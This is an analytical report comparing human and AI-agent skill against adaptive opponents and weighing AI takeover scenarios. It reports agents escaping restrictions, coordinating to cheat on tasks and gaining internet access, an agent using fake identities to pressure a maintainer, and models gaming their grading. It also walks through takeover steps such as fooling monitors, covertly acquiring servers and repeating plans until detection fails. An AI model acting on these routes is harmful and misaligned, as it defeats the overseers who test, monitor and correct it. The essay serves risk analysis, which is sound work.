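The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, and that trusting the intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, because a building about to collapse probably gives early signs and the commander has seen many fires.

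People can become skilled at tasks that involve an opponent. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular environments, since the best moves reliably improve the chance of success even though they sometimes fail. They put forecasts of individual share prices and long-range political events at the other extreme, where people can learn almost nothing useful. Skill can also vary within one job. Auditors who are expert at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, where somebody may be trying to mislead them.

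These conditions are close to those Wei gives for training an AI model. People who learn from experience also need frequent, trustworthy feedback, so a main premise of the proposed limit applies to them too.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, explain how experience can mislead. A kind environment gives plentiful, accurate feedback, and what people learn matches the situation where they use it, while in a wicked environment it doesn't match. Their example is a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

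KataGo learned in a wicked environment in this sense, because its self-play left out the ring positions that attackers later used against it. An opponent who adapts usually creates the same mismatch between training and later conditions. But Hogarth and colleagues note that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons.

Simple formulas often do better than people when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Rules do better because they weigh weak evidence the same way every time. But they need many similar past cases, a measurable result and conditions that are unlikely to change, so these findings are better evidence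 for AI in noisy environments than in hostile ones.

### Political experts and superforecasters

The political scientist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for three outcomes, typically that something would increase, decrease or stay the same. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 forecasts. The average expert was roughly as accurate as someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends did better. Experts forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, though they beat students who had read a short briefing.

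Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. People have done better at shorter-range forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency organised. Thousands of volunteers were scored on their answers to questions that mostly resolved within a year. Each year the team named the best 2% superforecasters, and about 70% of them kept that status the following year. Luck can't explain that much consistency, but the superforecasters also worked in groups with one another, which probably helped.

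People can learn to forecast when the questions are short-range and someone scores their answers. Most of Tetlock's earlier experts had neither advantage in their ordinary work. In 2026 the best bots matched professionals with strong forecasting records, which is a much higher standard than matching the average pundit.

### Spotting lies

People are only slightly better than chance at telling whether a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers' statements were true, without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

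This ability to detect lies would be nearly useless to a buyer whose suppliers are mostly honest. If 10 of 100 statements are lies and she judges them as accurately as the people in these studies, she will catch about 5 of the lies but wrongly doubt about 35 of the true statements. She would make about 40 mistakes, compared with 10 if she believed every statement.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006) analysed 108 studies in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* and found police officers, judges and psychologists no more accurate than students. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than the best guessers would have reached by luck.

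People seem to miss lies mainly because liars show only faint signs of lying. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, found that people mostly rely on the right cues, but that these cues are weak. A human or AI that was better at reading faces and voices would therefore be only slightly better at detecting lies.

In ordinary life people can also check a story. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked 202 students how they had most recently discovered a lie. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often days or weeks later. In Diplomacy, Cicero also defended itself without using demeanour, by considering what the other player would gain from breaking a promise.

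### Beating the market

Professional investors get fast and exact feedback, yet most do worse than the index they are trying to beat. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard Mid-Year 2025* (2025), 88.3% of actively managed American funds that invest in large companies trailed the S&P 500 over the 15 years to June 2025. Funds that closed or merged count as failures, because an investor could have chosen them at the start.

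S&P licenses its indexes to funds that copy them, so it benefits from this result. But Morningstar (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing active funds with actual index funds. Only 25% of active strategies survived and beat their passive counterparts over the ten years to June 2026. Success rates were lowest among funds that invest in large American companies.

Fees explain only part of the failure. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty report in *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* that 71% of share funds trailed their benchmarks over ten years even before fees. Good results also rarely last. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, only 4.5% of large-company funds that started in the top half stayed there for the next four years. If each year were a coin toss, 6.25% would have done so.

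These figures make the managers look less skilled than they are. A few very successful companies often produce much of an index's gain, so a fund that picks shares at random is likely to miss some of them and trail the index. In the second quarter of 2025, only 29% of the companies in the S&P 500 beat the index.

Managers also compete mostly with each other. Ganti (2026) recounts in *Measuring the Managers* that by the 1970s professionals had come to dominate trading that private investors had once led. The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that people who pick shares must as a group earn about the market's return before costs, since together they own nearly the same shares as the index. They can't all do better than average, however skilled they become. The trading agents in the live tests faced the same problem and also managed risk poorly.

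### Agreements that leave both sides worse off

Negotiators often fail to notice that they want the same thing. Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec (1996), in *Lose–Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making*, combined the results of 32 experiments involving more than 5,000 people. In such experiments, each side typically has a private list of how many points it would get for each possible term, and on at least one issue both sides get the most points from the same option. People failed to realise this about half the time. About 20% of the time they agreed on a different option, which was worse for both.

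For example, the manufacturer and its supplier might both prefer deliveries on Tuesday. If each assumes that the other wants Friday, they may compromise on Wednesday and both believe they have made a useful concession. They are unlikely to discover the mistake, because negotiators seldom compare private notes after signing.

Agents make a related mistake. Those that Cosentino and colleagues tested knew what the other side wanted but often made concessions for little in return. The tasks differ too much to compare the size of the errors, but untrained people are clearly not a high standard. The business students in *PieArena* are a better one, and the best agents performed at about their level.

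### What groups of people can do

All these studies concern individuals, or small teams of fund managers, working with limited information. A company seldom relies on one employee's ability to spot a liar. It asks for references, inspects the goods, makes a second person approve large payments and takes the supplier to court if necessary. Standard contracts contain penalties for late delivery because earlier buyers suffered from it, so a new buyer benefits from their experience without repeating it. On this view, it is fairer to compare agents with organisations, which are much harder to beat than individuals.

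There is good evidence for parts of this argument. Tetlock's team randomly assigned some volunteers to forecast in groups and others to work alone, and the groups were about 23% more accurate in the first year. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established dealer sell matched lots of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when he used his established name. He had a good record to lose under that name, so they didn't have to judge his honesty from his manner.

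The claim that institutions will protect people better than they protect agents is mostly conjecture. Organisations can fail when opponents adapt, as CISA's red team showed when it attacked two American organisations. Institutions can also help agents, which can check references, follow a purchasing procedure and use a standard contract. Project Vend became more profitable partly because Anthropic gave Claudius this kind of support.

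Humans may also be better at learning from a single encounter. A shopkeeper who has been cheated once will remember the customer and the trick. But Claudius soon went back on its decision to end discount codes, and the models in Payne's war games and Prediction Arena didn't seem to gain much from experience either.

These examples show a weakness in particular agents, most of them from 2025 or early 2026. None of the examples directly compares people with agents after the same bad experience, so the size of the human advantage is unknown. People can also learn the wrong lesson from one encounter. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which someone avoids an option after one bad result and never discovers that it is usually good. For example, a manufacturer that drops a supplier after a snowstorm delays one delivery may lose its best supplier.

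### One trick against a thousand copies

Copies of the same model are likely to share its weaknesses. Suppose a dishonest supplier needs 500 hours to find a trick that works on a particular buyer. Cheating 1,000 human buyers who each need a different trick would take 500,000 hours. If the buyers are all copies of one model, the same 500 hours could be enough to cheat all of them. The supplier can also practice on its own copy of the model, so its failed attempts don't alert any buyer.

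AI agents are more likely than people to share the same weaknesses, and this is the best-supported difference between the two in this report. Pelrine's ring attack worked on Go bots he had never trained against, and many of the memecoin agents bought the same token at about the same time. Differences in instructions, tools and memory may stop a trick from working on every copy of an agent, but an attacker needs only some copies to fail.

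People share weaknesses too, though to a lesser degree. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The error rate is about 50% at top universities and 90% at somewhat less selective ones. People also barely differ in how well they detect lies. A good confidence trick can therefore work on many people, but each attempt takes time and may make someone suspicious.

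Copies have a compensating advantage, because a developer can correct all of them at once. KataGo's developers could send every user a network that resisted the known ring attack, whereas a company has to train its employees one by one. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training on about 19,500 hospital employees over eight months. Trained employees fell for fake emails only 1.7% less often than untrained ones.

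A correction has to come in time, though, and somebody has to know it's needed. KataGo's patches came slowly, and the people with the weaker agent in Project Deal didn't notice that anything was wrong. A company that runs a downloaded model itself also gets the developer's corrections only if it installs the new version.

AI systems can also work in groups, as people do. Suppose three agents check a contract and each has a 20% chance of missing a hidden trap. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies that miss the same traps.

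The evidence on AI groups is mixed. The team of ten bots that tied with Metaculus's professionals shows that combining different systems can work well for forecasting. But Seymour Cash was a poor check on Claudius, and the agents in *Claude Coke* coordinated badly. It is still mostly conjecture that a varied group of agents would resist manipulation as well as a good human organisation.

### What the comparison does to the two versions of the limit

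Some of the failures that seem to support the strong version of the claim don't support it. An agent's failure to beat the stock market can't show that current training methods are at fault, because most professionals fail too. The same is true of spotting lies from a stranger's manner or forecasting politics ten years ahead. Better training can't solve these problems because the necessary information isn't available.

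A more useful test is a task at which skilled people clearly outperform beginners, which shows that the skill can be learned. Poker, short-range forecasting and research all qualify. Language models have improved quickly at poker and short-range forecasting without much special training, which counts against the strong version of the claim. Research is still better evidence for it, because agents still produce conclusions that experienced researchers reject.

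The comparison with humans doesn't undermine the weak version, which is about how fast AI improves on different tasks, not how well people do them. But slow progress matters more on tasks people do badly, because an agent that improves slowly at one of these may overtake people sooner than an agent that improves quickly at a task they do well. For instance, three leading models already do better than people at repeated rock-paper-scissors.

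Organised groups are harder for an agent to beat than individuals, and may become harder still as they adopt AI themselves. A supplier's agent might get a better price from a tired purchasing manager, but it would still have to deal with the purchasing company's lawyers, delivery records and possibly negotiating agent.

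## Whether an AI catastrophe requires defeating human opposition

An AI system that tried to seize power would face much tougher opponents than a purchasing department, including armies, intelligence agencies and rival AI companies. If agents stay bad at dealing with people who adapt, it is tempting to conclude that the attempt would fail and that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. That inference has two premises:

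1. Agents cannot prevail against people who resist and adapt.
2. An AI catastrophe would require them to.

Poker, cyber ranges and shopkeeping provide evidence about the first premise. Whether the second is true depends on how a catastrophe would happen. In some published scenarios, AI has to defeat people who fight back. In others, nobody organises a defence, or people do the fighting with AI's help.

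### Scenarios in which AI has to win

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if AIs with roughly human abilities coordinated against humanity. He leaves aside why they would want to. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His scenario goes roughly like this:

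1. Companies run huge numbers of copies because it is profitable. The AIs don't have to outwit anyone.
2. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, as rebels do before a revolution. They have to fool the people who test and monitor them.
3. They acquire a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that nobody can easily shut down. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting it for them, or secretly use a company's servers while pretending to do its work. They have to get past the company's security staff and anyone who might report them.
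4. From there they earn money, develop weapons and build robots until governments hesitate to attack. They have to keep the authorities unsure how serious the threat is.
5. They overpower whoever is still willing to fight.

The proposed limit would hinder every step after the first, though an agent could make up for some lack of skill by making many attempts. An agent that can persuade only one person in a hundred would still gain 100 allies by approaching 10,000 people, but the other 9,900 could report it.

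Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a far more capable AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also helped write a shorter version of the case, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). *The Problem* argues in four steps that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that the resulting superintelligence will pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethal.

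Human opponents matter only at the last step of this argument, and the definition of superintelligence largely implies that the AI could defeat them. A superintelligence substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones, so an AI with the proposed limit wouldn't qualify. The limit would therefore block the argument for as long as it lasted, but its existence wouldn't prove that developers will never build an AI without it.

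Bensinger and colleagues cite Go as evidence that AI doesn't stop at human level. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go is much easier to practise than war, and KataGo was still exploitable. Kaveh (2026) makes a related objection in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. In chess, you can safely predict that the stronger player will win even if you don't know how they'll do it, but in the physical world a clever plan can fail because materials take too long to arrive.

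### Scenarios in which nobody organises a defence

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, described two slower catastrophes in *What failure looks like* (2019). One starts from the same gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks as the proposed limit. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it is easy to see whether he does. It can't learn that way to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. The scenario then develops as follows:

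1. Companies, police forces and lawmakers use AI to pursue targets they can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes.
2. The AI finds ways to hit the target without achieving its purpose. Reported crime falls because people stop complaining, for example.
3. People notice and improve the targets, which works until the whole system is too complicated for them to understand.
4. Human intentions gradually stop influencing what happens. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

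In this scenario, an AI never has to beat an alert opponent. Most people may never agree that something has gone wrong, and many of them will be getting richer. If anything, the proposed limit makes the scenario more likely, because the trouble comes from AI being much better at measurable goals than at the ones people care about.

In Christiano's other scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system tries to score well because good scores lead to wider use. It has to outwit the people who test it, but training gives it practice at tasks like these tests. Later, a war or a serious cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once, and the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. A general may then find that the automated army ignores orders. The AI never has to defeat a human army, because people have already replaced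 much of it with machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither hostile AI nor a sudden leap in ability. In its scenario, companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments come to depend less on people's labour and taxes. People gradually lose influence over institutions that no longer need them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. The objection is fair, since people who lose their jobs can vote, strike and sue. But they would be resisting the companies and governments that profit from AI, which already employ lawyers and lobbyists. The proposed limit would help people in a different way, by keeping AI bad at diplomacy, management and political judgement, so that the people who do that work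 would keep their influence.

### When people do the fighting

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could also help a small group take power. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. A leader with AI systems that obey only him, perhaps because someone has secretly built in that loyalty, needs far fewer people. He could use the AI for surveillance, hacking and controlling weapons, then move against the courts and his rivals.

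The leader of a coup can do the work of outwitting rivals, as people did for centuries without AI, and leave the AI with tasks that are easier to check. Claude largely did such tasks in the Chinese espionage campaign, while people made the main decisions. The proposed limit therefore offers little protection against a coup.

An AI with its own goals could exploit human conflicts too. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said such an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. This takes some skill at persuasion, but people who already distrust the government are easier to persuade.

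### The sceptics' case

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing real power is much harder than breaking into computers. Steckler once commanded an American military company with about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He thinks an AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or frighten armed forces into not fighting.

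The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its military equipment, which is kept physically secure and offline. Steckler believes that agents in full control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of his company's equipment. Military drones still need people to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

Armed forces also replace old technology slowly; American nuclear command systems used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Automating an army enough for an AI to take it over would take a long time, and meanwhile the world would become more alert to the danger. Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles but thinks it is very unlikely to overcome them all.

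Kaveh adds that building a machine civilisation requires moving enormous amounts of material, and that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being noticed. Barak and Edelman's doubts about very long plans support this view.

Defenders would also have AI, which has already stopped or slowed AI attackers on simulated networks. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies and governments doesn't help if their AIs work together against all of them, but he assumed from the start that the AIs would cooperate.

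The evidence on whether AIs would cooperate with each other is mixed. The agents in *Claude Coke* coordinated badly, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that escaped their restrictions in the summer of 2026 and coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain internet access.

The sceptics give much stronger reasons to doubt a sudden military takeover within a few years than to doubt a slow loss of human influence or a coup by a general whose troops already follow his orders. Steckler himself considers badly controlled AI a large-scale danger, especially in military use, even if it never overthrows a government.

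### A plan with 100 steps

Suppose a plan has 100 steps and any detection ends it. If the chance of detection at each step is 1%, the plan has about a 37% chance of finishing. If the chance of detection is 5%, the plan's chance of finishing falls to 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A modest improvement in security at every step can therefore make a feasible plan very unlikely to succeed.

But an AI might be able to try more than once. If it makes 20 independent attempts with a 0.6% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.994^20, or about 11%. The result depends mostly on what happens after a failure:

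| After each failed attempt | Chance that one of up to 20 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| Everyone is alert and no further attempt is possible | 0.6% |
| Defenders learn, and the chance of detection per step rises by 1 percentage point | 0.9% |
| Nobody learns anything | 11% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance of detection per step falls by 0.25 percentage points | 99% |

All four cases start at 5% per step. If one failure alerts everyone, the sceptics are right about plans of this kind. If failures go unnoticed, or the attacker learns more from them than the defenders do, even a poor plan may eventually succeed.

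The 2026 incidents show that failures don't always alert everyone, and the early failures evidently didn't prevent the later ones. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and in August the situation turned out to be much worse than its first announcements had implied.

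These were small failures, though, and an attempt to seize a military base would presumably get a much stronger response. Christiano argued in a 2019 essay that there may be no useful warning in between, because if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to take expensive precautions. Karnofsky likewise expects scattered incidents that don't make the world stop using AI.

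The calculation also oversimplifies in ways that favour each side. Attempts by copies of one model are not fully independent, because a developer who catches one copy can retrain them all. Detection also doesn't always end an attack, since CISA's red team eventually took over even the network whose staff had quickly caught its first intrusion.

### AI research as a way round the limit

The strong version of the limit applies only to current training methods. AI systems might help invent better ones, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks they are well suited to this work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he compares AI research to the kind of mathematics AI now excels at. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, and experiments can measure that. They don't need a deep theory of why the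 method works.

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI research is largely checkable, so agents can become excellent at it through the usual training.
2. These agents find methods that let a model learn from far fewer attempts.
3. A model trained with such methods learns negotiation or strategy from a little experience, as people do.

A model can't attempt the same supply contract 32 times, but neither can a human negotiator. If the argument is right, the strong version could be true of today's methods without offering lasting protection. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

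The main objection is that someone must first decide what to measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague concepts into measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that better learning methods tend to be useful in many fields. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to translate text, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

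Patel also cites a study, which he helped fund, of how language-model pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. In the study, better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and more machine-written text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

This answers part of Wu's objection, but Patel's measures don't test how a model copes with a determined opponent. A new video game tests whether a model learns quickly, but nobody rewrites the game to exploit what the model has learned. In Asterisk's 2025 discussion, Ajeya Cotra asked how well training in games and simulations would transfer to making money or avoiding shutdown, and noted that good tests of transfer are hard to build without knowing what a model was trained on. Judging by Epoch AI's test, agents also need to improve a lot at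 inventing training methods.

Experts disagree about how fast this could happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself explosively without much more computing power or new data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. He expects current weaknesses, such as needing so much data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is automated.

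### Christiano's three-year warning

In November 2026 Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and have the final say over what happens, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

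In an interview a week later, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one-third unless developers slow down. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

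The reason Christiano gave in Toronto, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), was his worry that training rewards a model for getting a high score instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His example was the AISI test in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. That incident supports his concern about what agents will do when people get in their way, but it is weaker evidence that they would win, because the maintainer didn't give in.

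His reasons for expecting such powerful AI so soon come mostly from checkable work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the growing automation of AI development. Constantin reports that he also cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month.

Christiano's forecast for the next three years therefore depends heavily on whether progress in research and mathematics will carry over to dealing with people who resist. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he expects it to, even for a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is wrong, a takeover by 2029 is much less likely. The first catastrophe he described in 2019 could still happen, because it doesn't require an AI that can defeat human opposition.
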